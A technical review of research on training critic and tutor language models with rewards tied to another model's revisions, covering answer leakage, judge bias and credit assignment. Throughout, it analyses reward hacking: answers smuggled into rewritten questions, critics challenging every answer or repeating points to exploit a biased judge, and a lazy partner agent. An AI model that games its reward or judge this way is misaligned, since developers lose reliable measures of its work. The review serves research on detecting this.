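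Even with the full method, the tutors still sometimes handed over the solution. The 14B model did so in 32% of conversations, down from 98%, and the best tutor, a 27B model, did so in 9% both before and after training.

For critics, the gates are easier to adopt than the hidden transcript. An actor usually revises after reading a single critique, so hiding that critique would leave the actor with nothing to use. A developer can still have a judge reject critiques that state the answer. The ban on naming the method would rarely apply, because it ends once the student makes a first attempt, and a critic always comments on an existing attempt.

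### Support that the tutor never withdraws

Good tutors reduce their help as the student improves, for instance by assigning independent work. In a separate set of simulated lessons, the trained 27B tutor assigned independent work in 0.0% of its moves. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its moves, and explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%.

Macina and colleagues attribute the loss of independent work to the length of the episode. Withdrawing support helps over several problems, but the episode ends after one. Independent work was probably a disadvantage within the episode, because it took up turns that could have gone to drawing out reasoning the student would use in the test. If it had been harmless, some of it might have survived, as praise did, at about 2% of moves before and after training.

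Likewise, a critic trained on single revisions gets no reward for advice that would help an actor avoid similar mistakes later, such as always checking a multiplication by estimation, unless that advice also fixes the current answer.

### Measuring how predictable the answer becomes

Judge models are slow and can be inconsistent. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, detect leaks with a calculation instead. They train a refiner, a model that rewrites a question before a frozen solver answers it, and reward it with 1 if the solver is right. The refiner could cheat by writing the answer into the question. To catch this, a separate model measures the correct answer's perplexity, which is low when the answer is easy to predict. For an answer of L tokens with total probability P:

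perplexity = exp(−(log P) ÷ L)

For a one-token answer, this is simply 1 divided by its probability. The refiner loses 1 point if:

perplexity given the original question ÷ perplexity given the rewritten question > 5

In one example, the correct answer is 7, and its perplexity given the original question is 35.81. Adding the sentence "It can be shown that the answer is seven" lowers the perplexity to 1.10. If 7 is a single token, its probability rises from about 2.8% to about 91%. The ratio of the two perplexities is 32.6, so the penalty applies and cancels the reward for a correct answer. Rewriting "What is 1+1?" as "Compute the sum of 1 and 1" lowers the answer's perplexity only from 1.26 to 1.08, a ratio of 1.17, so there is no penalty.

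The method also catches disguised answers. Writing that the answer equals 2³ − 1, for example, gives a ratio of 17.5. In a test with planted leaks, the threshold of 5 caught about 87% of them, while a threshold of 10 caught only half.

However, perplexity cannot fall below 1, so the ratio can never exceed the starting perplexity. If a one-token answer already has a probability above 20%, the refiner can therefore state it outright without penalty. This applies to simple questions like 1 + 1 and to many multiple-choice questions with four options, where a random guess has a 25% chance of being right.

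The threshold would also penalize some good critiques, because a good critique is supposed to make the right answer more likely. If pointing out that six times eight is 48 raised the probability of 43 from 10% to 60%, the ratio would be 6, and the critic would lose its reward despite making a true and useful comment. A developer would need to set the threshold using honest critiques of the same kind of work.

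Removing the penalty lowered final accuracy by a modest 0.6 to 2.2 points across three solvers and two benchmarks. Without it, accuracy on validation problems rose quickly and later declined, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. They also warn that leaking the answer can cause catastrophic failure with unfamiliar solvers.

### Interpreting low leak rates

Some studies find very little handover. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to check feedback from 13 teacher models on mathematics and language puzzles. It found leaks in no more than 5% of the responses. But the teachers were off-the-shelf models that had been told not to reveal the answer and had not been trained on the student's success. The figure therefore measures how often such models leak before training, and doesn't show how a revision-based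 reward would change that. The tutor trained with λ = 0 had a similar instruction and leaked in 89.5% of its conversations.

The 5% is also a share of individual responses, and a student in the main experiments could receive up to nine pieces of feedback on one problem. If each piece had an independent 5% chance of containing a leak, 37% of conversations with all nine would contain at least one.

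Leaks were least common when the teacher had not seen the answer or a solution. *SocraticPO* (2026), which uses a teacher's guidance to train a student model, also reports that teachers with the answer may leak specific hints even when told not to. Giving the teacher the answer lowered the student's performance in most cases, possibly because the teacher worked backwards from the answer instead of diagnosing the student's reasoning. It is therefore safer to use the answer key only to compute the reward and keep it out of the critic's prompt.

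Whether the critic leaks the answer also depends on how the other model behaves. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) tested tutors with simulated students that pressed for the answer. In conversations of several turns, the leak rates of three tutor models rose from 10% to 34%, from 4% to 70% and from 14% to 82%. An audit with a cooperative student would have missed most of these leaks.

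The definition of handover can affect the measured rate even more. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reported a rate of 29.3% for the untrained model that TutorRL started from. Under stricter rules, Macina and colleagues found handover in 93% of that model's conversations and 83% of the trained tutor's. Cupiał and colleagues give an example of helpful feedback on a visual puzzle in which the teacher lists the exact rotation for every part of the solution. The student still has to draw the result, but this feedback would probably count as handover under the stricter rules.

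The best evidence that a model rewarded for another model's success need not hand over the answer is in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a 7B model trained to write up to ten hints per problem for a frozen 32B solver, and rewarded when the solver succeeded. The hint writer was prompted not to solve the problem, but was not penalized for leaking the answer. Of the problems that the solver had failed 128 times in a row, it solved 19.0% in 128 new attempts without hints and 39.2% in 128 new attempts with hints. An audit found the correct answer in only 0.44% of the hints. These leaks affected 3% of the problems, so they could explain only a small part of the 20-point improvement.

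Training could evidently have taught the small hint writer to solve some of these hard problems, and stating the answers would have earned a high reward. When Labiad and colleagues trained the same model to answer directly, it was right 16.3% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 2.2% for the solver with hints. Perhaps the hint writer didn't learn to state answers because the instruction not to solve the problem kept them so rare that training had few to reinforce. The audit may also understate how often it tried to give the answer away, because it counted only correct answers. On hard problems, most stated answers will be wrong, so an audit of a critic should count those too.

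## Measuring how much of the improvement the critic caused

In the egg problem, a false critique earned full reward because the actor found its own mistake on a second look. A critic can also correctly point out that six times eight is 48 and earn no reward because the actor then makes a mistake in the subtraction. A revision-based reward therefore combines what the critique contributed, what the actor would have improved anyway, and how well the actor carries out advice.

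Actors often fail to use good advice. *Feedback Friction* (2025) documents this failure in models as large as Claude 3.7 and Llama-4-Maverick. The paper rules out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as causes, but has no definitive explanation. Changing how the models sampled their answers helped only modestly. If an actor fails to use sound critiques, its critic gets low rewards for them, and the reward doesn't show which model was at fault.

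### Larger critics and larger actors

Kim and colleagues ran a controlled comparison in which they enlarged either the critic or the actor, which gives an idea of how much each contributes. They used 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a benchmark of writing assignments. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, rated the quality of each critique and how closely the actor followed it, and the benchmark's own evaluator scored the texts. The table shows averages of their individual comparisons on a 10-point scale.

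| Change | Quality of the critique | How closely the actor followed it | Improvement of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic, same actor (5 comparisons) | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Larger actor, same critique (4 comparisons) | none | +1.29 | +0.39 |

In two of the five comparisons, the actor followed the larger critic's advice less closely than the smaller one's. In one example, an 8B actor had to revise a martial-arts story. An 8B critic asked for local changes, such as adding a former rival and giving the mentor a bigger part, and the actor made most of them. A 32B critic proposed redesigning the symbolism, motives, climax and ending together. The judge rated the 32B critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the actor adopted only isolated pieces of it and scored 3.50 for following the advice, compared with 8.75 with the 8B critic. Kim and colleagues picked the example because it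 fits this pattern, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Larger actors clearly carried out more of the same advice, but some of the extra 0.39 points may have nothing to do with the advice. A 32B model that rewrites a 4B model's text would probably improve it even with no critique, and this comparison did not include a rewrite without a critique as a control.

### A reward for advice that the actor followed

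Kim and colleagues designed a reward, TAISCORE, to give critics credit only for improvements that their advice brought about. The judge model receives the task, the first answer, the critique and the revision together, and gives four diagnostic scores from 1 to 10:

- whether the critique is faithful to the text, specific, important and actionable
- whether the revision follows the critique
- whether the revision improves the aspect that the critique addressed
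- whether the critique and the revision stay true to the original task

The judge writes the diagnostic scores first so that they guide its final score, which is from 1 to 10. Only the final score is used as the reward. The judge is told to give a low score if the text improved for reasons unrelated to the critique. The advice to add back the broken eggs should therefore score badly, because it was wrong and the actor ignored it.

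The judge never receives a revision written without the critique, so it can only infer what the critique changed. Suppose an actor nearly always strengthens its conclusion on a second pass. A critic that recommends a stronger conclusion will then get a high score, because the advice is reasonable, the revision matches it and the conclusion is better, even though the actor would have made the same change without the critique. TAISCORE rewards a match between advice and revision, which is evidence that the advice had an effect but doesn't measure that effect.

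Qwen3-8B was both the actor and the starting point for the critic. For each first answer, GRPO compared four critiques, each followed by one revision. Kim and colleagues used 6,000 prompts for creative writing and 6,000 for research reports. They also trained two critics for comparison. One received an outcome-gain reward, for which the judge compared the revision with the first answer without reading the critique and returned 1, 0.5 or 0. The other received a critique-quality reward, for which the judge rated the critique on six criteria without reading the revision.

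To check that the scores did not depend on one judge, gpt-oss-120B, Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 revisions, four for each of 200 prompts. The two judges shared at least one top-scoring revision for 89.5% of the prompts, though ties for first place make this more likely. Among pairs that neither judge had tied, they agreed on the better revision 77.9% of the time, while chance agreement would be 50%. But the critiques in this check came from the untrained Qwen3-8B. The judges might agree less when the critiques come from a critic that has learned during training what gpt-oss-120B scores highly.

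### Subtracting the effect of a second attempt

Kim and colleagues ran a set of controls in which the same actor revised the same first answers, which averaged 72.33 on WritingBench, and only the feedback varied. They kept every revision, good or bad. The last column shows each gain minus the 0.97 points that the actor gained with no critique.

| Feedback given to the actor | Gain over the first answer | Gain beyond no critique |
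|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0 |
| The same generic critique every time | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| A TAISCORE critic's comments on a different text | 0.55 | −0.42 |
| Critique from untrained gpt-oss-120B | 1.49 | 0.52 |
| Critique from the critic trained on critique quality | 1.90 | 0.93 |
| Critique from the critic trained on outcome gain | 2.11 | 1.14 |
| Critique from the TAISCORE critic | 2.78 | 1.81 |

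A second attempt alone accounts for about two thirds of the apparent benefit for the untrained critic, nearly half for the outcome-gain critic and about a third for the TAISCORE critic. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) also defines the gain from a critique as the score with a critic minus the score of a matched pipeline without one.

The three controls measure different things. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how reinforcement learning assigns credit, makes the general point that an action's effect is defined only relative to some alternative. Revising with no critique is the right alternative for measuring what the critic adds to a second attempt. The generic critique tests whether any request to improve the text would have done as well. The critique from another text tests whether the advice has to fit the text at hand. Subtracting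 the result of that last control would put the TAISCORE critic's benefit at 2.23 points, which is too high because misplaced advice made the revisions worse than no advice did. This control is still an easy way to detect empty critiques, since swapping critiques between texts would make little difference if the critic always gave much the same advice.

Kim and colleagues did not include a control with critiques from the untrained Qwen3-8B, so some of the 1.81-point benefit of having the TAISCORE critic may have existed before training. Comparing the three trained critics avoids this problem because they all started from that model. In that comparison, TAISCORE leads the outcome-gain reward by 0.67 points.

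The TAISCORE critic's lead shrank when the critiques were used to train the actor with DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely. Each pair contained a first answer and a revision that the judge rated above it, with the revision as the preferred text. After this training, the actor scored 75.18 with the critique-quality critic, 75.41 with untrained gpt-oss-120B, 75.63 with the outcome-gain critic and 75.96 with the TAISCORE critic. The gap was wider on one part of another benchmark, HelloBench, where the actor scored 45.1 with the outcome-gain critic, 50.9 with the untrained critic and 53.8 with the TAISCORE critic. In a blind comparison on 50 WritingBench prompts, human raters preferred the actor trained with the TAISCORE critic on 35 prompts and the one trained with gpt-oss-120B on 7.

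All four actors improved by about 3 points or more on WritingBench, and the choice of critic changed the result by less than 0.8 points. It is unclear how much of the shared improvement came from the critiques. Training on revisions written without a critique, with the judge selecting the better ones, might have produced much of the same gain, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

### Why the subtraction does not improve the training

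Subtracting the no-critique baseline from the reward, so that the critic is rewarded only for what it adds, has no effect under GRPO if all the critiques in a group concern the same answer. The difference reward trained the same critic as the final-answer reward for the same reason.

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for teams of language models. If a developer values an agent's message by comparing the outcome with one in which the agent contributes nothing, the values of all the messages the agent could have sent at that point shift by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

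The baseline, which is the score the actor would have reached without the critique, matters when a developer compares critiques of different answers, for instance to pick the best ones for fine-tuning. If one critique raises an essay's score from a baseline of 79 to 80 and another raises a different essay's score from 62 to 70, a developer who picks by final score will choose the first critique, which added 1 point, over the second, which added 8.

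Within a group, the larger problem is luck. Suppose critique A leads to a correct revision 60% of the time and critique B 40% of the time. If the actor revises once with each, A scores higher in 36% of cases, B scores higher in 16%, and they tie in 48%. With four revisions per critique, A scores higher 59% of the time, and with sixteen, more than 80%. Subtracting a baseline would not change any of these figures.

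Chen and colleagues give a formula for this noise. If the critic writes n critiques and the actor revises c times with each, the noise in a critique's score relative to the others has the variance:

(σ² ÷ c) × n ÷ (n − 1)

Here σ² is the variance of the reward when the actor revises repeatedly with the same critique. For a right-or-wrong reward and an even chance of success, σ² is 0.25. With four critiques, the typical error is 0.58 with one revision each and 0.29 with four revisions each. Both errors are larger than the 0.2 difference between critiques A and B, so training has to average over many groups before it reliably favours A. In six arrangements of two to ten agents, the observed noise was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the prediction.

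Chen and colleagues also tested how well repeated runs rank messages, using one model that writes a plan for a mathematics problem and another that solves the problem from the plan. Four solutions per plan produced a ranking that correlated at 0.69 with a reference based on 16 fresh solutions per plan. Two such references correlated with each other at only 0.73, so four solutions came close to the best possible result. A model trained on the same data to predict each plan's value reached only 0.29. However, ties were common. When they split the solutions into halves to check whether both gave the same ranking, at least one half tied all the plans in 174 of 500 groups.

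Repeating the revision step is practical in critic training because the actor usually reads only the question, its first answer and the critique, all of which a developer can supply again exactly. An agent halfway through editing files or using a website is harder to return to the same point, because restoring the text of its conversation is not enough. Repetition also takes more computing time, and it cannot make the reward a better measure of whether the critique is true. If a false critique reliably makes the actor recheck its work and find the real mistake, more revisions will only confirm that the false critique earns a high reward.

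### When the actor changes

So far, only the critic has been trained. If developers also train the actor, the critic can become less useful without getting worse, because the actor stops making the mistakes that the critic learned to find. The actor may also become able to follow advice that was once too hard for it, but a critic that learned to avoid such advice will not give it.

Kim and colleagues addressed this by alternating the two kinds of training for three rounds. In each round, they trained the critic with the current actor on 2,000 prompts, then trained the actor on 2,000 pairs made with the new critic. The actor reached 76.72 on WritingBench, compared with 75.96 for a single-stage version, in which they trained each model once on the same total amount of data. Human raters preferred the alternating version on 36 of 50 prompts and the single-stage version on 5. But alternation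 also meant that in later rounds the actor learned from revisions by its own latest version, which might have helped even if the critic had not changed. Three rounds with a fixed TAISCORE critic would have separated the two effects.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues tested the fit between critic and actor more directly. They trained three copies of the same 8B critic, each with a different actor, then used all three to produce training pairs for Qwen3-8B.

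| Actor used to train the critic | Gain for Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.63 |

Untrained gpt-oss-120B, a larger critic, had produced a gain of 3.08 in the same role, more than either critic trained with another actor. A critic trained with a 3B actor may learn to request only the small edits that actor can manage, and then request too little from an 8B actor. Both of the other actors were smaller than Qwen3-8B, so the experiment doesn't show whether training with a stronger actor would also make a critic less useful, or whether the problem is limited to weaker actors.

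In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in agents that shop online, do simulated household chores, run simulated science experiments and search for answers. They found that the most common causes of the agents' failures changed between early, middle and late training. They then compared a critic that trained alongside the agent with a frozen one. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-4B.

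| Task | No critic | Frozen critic | Critic trained with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (WebShop) | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Science (SciWorld) | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Search (DeepSearch) | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

On two of the four tasks, the agent did worse with the frozen critic than with no critic. Li and colleagues attribute this to outdated advice, but the frozen critic seems to have had no training at all, so its advice may have been poor from the start. The training curves for WebShop support their explanation better, because the frozen critic looked strong early and fell behind later. A cleaner test would train a critic for a while, freeze it, and measure at intervals how much it still helps compared with no critique. *CAFE* (2026) is motivated by the same concern about search agents and also alternates the two kinds of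 training, but it uses a single model in both roles.

As the actor gets better, there is also less left to gain. Li and colleagues therefore reward the critic with a logarithm of the improvement:

reward = ln((1.1 − first score) ÷ (1.1 − revised score))

By this formula, raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 gives a reward of 0.29, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 gives only 0.05. But every critique in a group concerns the same first attempt, so the first score also cancels out here. The formula can still affect training because it enlarges the differences between revised scores near the top of the scale. Replacing it with the plain improvement lowered the WebShop score by 3.3 points and the SciWorld score by 4.3.

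### A partner that stops contributing

A critic trained alone may stop criticizing when pressing for changes no longer increases its reward. Training two models together on a shared reward creates another risk, that one does all the work while the other receives the same reward. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lists this free-riding among the recurring failures of such teams. Of the 84 works in that survey, only the one by Chen and colleagues explicitly estimates the value of an individual message by comparing it with alternatives.

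*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study. It examines ReMA, a system in which a planning agent decides what to do next and a reasoning agent does the calculations, in alternating turns. Both agents are the same model with different instructions, and both are trained on whether the final answer is right. After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank or repeated what the planner had written. In one example, the agents were asked how many ways there are to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the two Ls but not the two Es, and calculated 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent returned a blank, the planner declared the problem finished, and the reasoning agent then copied the planner's wrong answer.

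Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both the planner and the reasoning agent had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after. An instruction never to give trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6% but did not fully restore the reasoning agent's influence.

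Zhang and colleagues trace part of the laziness to the training formula, which divides each conversation's contribution by its number of turns. If one conversation reaches the right answer in two turns and another in four, each turn gets a weight of one half in the first and one quarter in the second, so the shorter conversation's turns are reinforced twice as strongly. This favours blank replies, which tend to shorten conversations. They say the formula also favours short conversations among those that fail, but their theorem implies the reverse, because doubling the weight then doubles the penalty on each turn. The formula can therefore explain why laziness spreads through conversations that succeed, but not through those that fail.

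Critic training with one critique and one revision always has the same number of turns, so it does not have this bias. A system that revises until the critic endorses the answer could have it, and the bias would favour early endorsement.

Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds a small reward for influence. For each message, the training system compares how likely the next message is with and without it, then averages the result over messages with nearly the same meaning. (The printed formula subtracts the two in an order that would reward messages for having less influence, presumably by mistake.) The reasoning agent also learns to discard its earlier work and start again when that work is misleading. With these changes, both agents' influence rose throughout training. The table gives the average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

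| Model size | One agent, trained alone | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.7 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7B | 55.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14B | 58.1 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

Without the remedy, two agents did worse than one at every model size. On OlympiadBench, the 7B system scored 52.3 with the full method, 47.9 when Zhang and colleagues restored the division by the number of turns, and 45.3 when they removed the influence reward, so both changes seem to matter. They also had a separate model score every turn of the original system, but training collapsed within about 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking.

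Rewarding influence is particularly risky for critics, because a message can be influential and wrong. For example, the misplaced critiques in the WritingBench controls made the actor's revisions worse. Dr. MAMR gives the influence reward only a tenth of the weight of the outcome, which limits the risk. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, credit each agent with the difference between the team's result and the result without that agent, so an influential but harmful message loses credit. This often improved their two-agent systems, though the gains varied between models and datasets.

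When a critic and an actor are trained together, the simplest check is to repeat the no-critique control at every checkpoint. If the gap between revisions with and without a critique shrinks, the critic may have stopped contributing, or the actor may have learned to apply the critic's lessons in its first answer, as Kim and colleagues trained their actor to do. Pairing the current critic with an earlier version of the actor can help separate the two explanations. If the critic still improves that actor's work as much as it once did, the critic has not deteriorated, and the gap has shrunk because the current actor benefits less from critiques.

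## Scoring revisions with a judge model

When a judge model scores the revisions instead of an answer key, the critic earns reward for any change the judge likes. Yu and colleagues call their version of this reward critique utility. The actor writes several revisions using the same critique, and the judge compares each one with the original answer:

critique utility = (revisions preferred + ½ × ties) ÷ all revisions

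If the judge prefers three of five revisions, calls one a tie and rejects one, the utility is 0.7.

### The break-even point under a judge

If the actor leaves an endorsed answer unchanged, the comparison is a tie and the critic gets a reward of 0.5. The critic therefore gets more reward on average by pushing for a revision than by endorsing the answer whenever the judge prefers revisions to originals more often than the reverse, for whatever reason. The critic's estimate of whether the original was right matters only if it helps predict the judge's preference.

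With a judge that cared only about correctness and never made mistakes, the break-even point would be f/(f + d), as with an answer key. But real judges also have preferences between two answers that are equally right or equally wrong. Let b be the average score the judge gives a revision in those cases, so that 0.5 is neutral. If the judge still recognises every repair and every spoiled answer, the expected reward for pushing is:

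q(1 − d)b + (1 − q)(f + (1 − f)b)

The table shows when this exceeds 0.5, for a fix rate of 0.2 and a damage rate of 0.1.

| Score for a revision that leaves correctness unchanged (b) | Pushing pays when q is below |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.55 | 0.97 |
| 0.56 or more | any value |

A slight bias in the judge model has a large effect because most revisions neither fix nor damage the answer, so the bias decides most comparisons.

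### A judge that prefers longer answers

Suppose the judge prefers the longer of two equally correct answers 60% of the time, and the actor always makes an answer longer when the critic challenges it. The critic reviews 1,000 answers, of which 850 are right. Endorsing them all earns 500 points. Challenging them all has these results:

| Transition | Answers | Average score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
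| Right to right | 765 | 0.6 | 459 |
| Right to wrong | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong to right | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Wrong to wrong | 120 | 0.6 | 72 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 561 |

The critic earns 12% more by challenging everything, although accuracy falls from 85.0% to 79.5%. It doesn't need to find a fault, since a request like "explain each step more fully" would be enough. With a neutral judge, the same behaviour would earn 472.5 points, less than the critic would earn by endorsing.

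### How Yu and colleagues trained their critics

Yu and colleagues trained five critics with 7 to 13 billion parameters using their method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO). They collected 8,000 first answers from four Llama models, covering dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code. Each critic wrote four critiques of each answer, and the actor wrote five revisions with each critique. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared every revision with the original answer twice, reversing the order the second time to cancel any preference for one position. This made ten judgements per critique and about 320,000 per critic.

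The goal of training was then to multiply each critique's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(utility ÷ 0.1). If one critique has a utility of 0.8 and another has 0.6, the ratio of the first's probability to the second's should therefore increase by a factor of about 7.4.

Two features of this design limit what it can show about reward hacking. All the critiques came from the untrained critics, so training reinforced the best of a fixed set. With GRPO, a critic keeps writing new critiques as it changes, so training has many more chances to reinforce whatever the judge wrongly rewards. The critics also had little opportunity to endorse an answer. Most of their instructions asked for suggestions for improvement, those for question answering and mathematics told most critics to "find problems", and the actor always had to revise. The reward could therefore affect which changes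 the critics requested, but the design hardly tested whether they would stop endorsing good answers.

### How much the critics added

In the main test, GPT-4 compared five actors' revisions with the originals on 2,500 new prompts. Yu and colleagues trained a second version of each critic on the Qwen judge's direct preferences between critiques. The table gives average utility, multiplied by 100.

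| Critic | Untrained | Trained on critique preferences | Trained on critique utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

Training on critique utility raised the score by 8 to 15 points. However, actors that revised their own answers without a separate critic scored 72.6, higher than three of the five untrained critics. The best of the trained critics scored 34.3 points above the neutral value of 50, but self-refinement accounts for 22.6 of those points, about two thirds.

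The strongest actor, LLaMA-3-70B, scored 87.5 by self-refinement, 79.4 with the untrained LLaMA-3-8B critic, and 89.1 with the trained one. When the judge picks an actor's unaided revisions this often, training gives a critic almost no incentive to endorse the original answer, because nearly any request for changes will get a reward above 0.5.

The code results suggest that the judge rewarded much more than correctness. With the trained LLaMA-3-8B critic, utility on MBPP programming problems was 78.3, while the share of correct programs rose from 35.8% to 41.1%. A judge that scored only correctness would have given a utility of about 53. Some of the difference may reflect real improvements, such as clearer code, but we can't tell how much from the score.

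### Checks against answer keys and human raters

The best evidence that the critics did more than raise the judge's scores comes from ten benchmarks with answer keys or tests. Some results for the LLaMA-3-8B critic follow, as percentages of correct answers averaged over the actors. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and BBH contains varied reasoning problems.

| Benchmark | First answer | Self-refinement | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
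|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.5 | 54.8 | 59.4 | 67.7 |
| BBH | 39.7 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 53.5 |
| GSM8K | 42.1 | 54.4 | 58.1 | 71.0 |
| MATH | 17.1 | 22.9 | 25.4 | 32.3 |
| MBPP | 35.8 | 37.2 | 39.3 | 41.1 |

Across the five critics and ten benchmarks, the trained critic outperformed its untrained version in 49 of 50 comparisons. A judge's bias toward long or confident answers could not by itself produce these gains.

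The mathematics results are weaker evidence about training without ground truth, because the judge's instructions for mathematics included a reference answer. The judge had no reference answer for question answering or code. The improvement over the untrained critic was large for question answering but only about 2 points on MBPP, a code benchmark. All these figures are net changes, so the number of correct answers that revisions made wrong could have risen even where the overall score improved.

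The benchmarks also don't rule out answer handover, since only UltraCM's instructions prohibited the critic from giving the answer. Handover seems less likely to explain the results of the LLaMA-2-7B critic, which raised average accuracy on GSM8K to 64.3%, because the same model wrote the lowest-rated first answers of the five when used as an actor.

The dialogue and summary tasks had no answer key, so the main check was human opinion. Three doctoral students compared revisions that LLaMA-2-7B made with different critiques, using 40 answers per task. The table compares the trained LLaMA-3-8B critic with its untrained version.

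| Task | Trained critic's revision preferred | Tie | Untrained critic's revision preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 22 | 9 | 9 |
| Summaries | 23 | 7 | 10 |
| Question answering | 15 | 8 | 17 |
| Mathematics | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| Code | 16 | 13 | 11 |

The raters preferred the revisions made with the trained critic overall, but not on question answering. GPT-4's utility score for that task had risen from 82.0 to 94.2, yet the raters slightly preferred the revisions made with the untrained critic. With only 40 answers and one actor, this could be chance, but it would also be expected if some of the increase came from bias in GPT-4's scoring.

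The raters compared two revisions at a time, never a revision with the original answer. Their preferences therefore show that training the critic led to better revisions, but not that the revisions were better than the original answers, which is what critique utility is supposed to measure.

### Choosing a judge by its accuracy

Yu and colleagues also retrained the LLaMA-3-8B critic with other judges. The accuracy column shows how often each judge chose the better of two responses on RewardBench, a standard test for judges.

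| Training judge | Accuracy on RewardBench | Critic's utility, scored by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 90.1% | 83.6 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 89.3% | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.1% | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6% | 84.7 |
| The untrained critic itself | 69.7% | 82.6 |
| PairRM | 54.2% | 77.5 |

The critic that learned from judgements it made before training did almost as well as those trained with much more accurate judges. Even PairRM, which was barely better than chance on RewardBench, raised utility from 75.8 to 77.5. Perhaps averaging many judgements removed most of the random error, or perhaps the judges shared preferences with GPT-4 that the benchmark doesn't measure. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that a judge's accuracy on benchmarks may not predict how well it works as a training reward.

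### Inflated scores without any training

A judge's scores can drift from human opinion even when no model is being trained. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite 23 human-written college application essays five times each, using feedback and scores from a second copy of GPT-3.5. Three human raters scored every version using the same criteria as the judge.

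The judge and the raters gave the original essays similar scores. As the rewriting went on, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both the judge and the raters saw continued improvement. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human ratings also rose in later rounds.

The cause seems to have been the shared conversation. Another copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay separately gave scores close to the human ratings. When the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge and the human raters was no longer statistically significant. These models are now old, but the experiment suggests that showing the judge only the task and the answers is an easy precaution. Yu and colleagues' judge worked this way, but the TAISCORE judge cannot because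 it also has to read the critique.

### Critics that multiplied their comments

The most direct evidence that critics exploit a model-based score comes from a study that rewarded critiques rather than revisions. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two responses, critique them and choose the better one. Part of the reward depended on another model's rating of how closely the critique matched one written by a person.

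Wang and colleagues first scored critiques by recall, the share of the human's points that also appeared in the model's critique. The models learned to write too many critiques, which raised the reward but lowered their performance on benchmarks. Wang and colleagues then used an F1 score, which also penalises points the human did not make. Late in longer training runs, the models began repeating identical critiques. Their outputs became very long, and the similarity reward rose while the models chose the better response less often. Wang and colleagues then instructed the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

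A reward based on revisions doesn't depend directly on how many points the critic makes, so repeating points would raise the reward only if it led to revisions that the judge preferred. That could happen if each additional point made the actor write more and the judge favoured longer revisions.

Asking a model whether each critique is correct may not reliably prevent this. In a test by Wang and colleagues on 49 labelled critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5-mini only 49%. When the two models instead compared each critique's main points with a human critique, their accuracy rose to 92% and 86%, but this method requires people to write critiques.

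### Judges that follow a rubric

Some developers give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for each task, instead of asking for an overall preference. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to answer medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They checked the judge's decisions with a panel of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For each criterion that the judge newly marked as satisfied, they recorded whether all three panel models marked it as unsatisfied.

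| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

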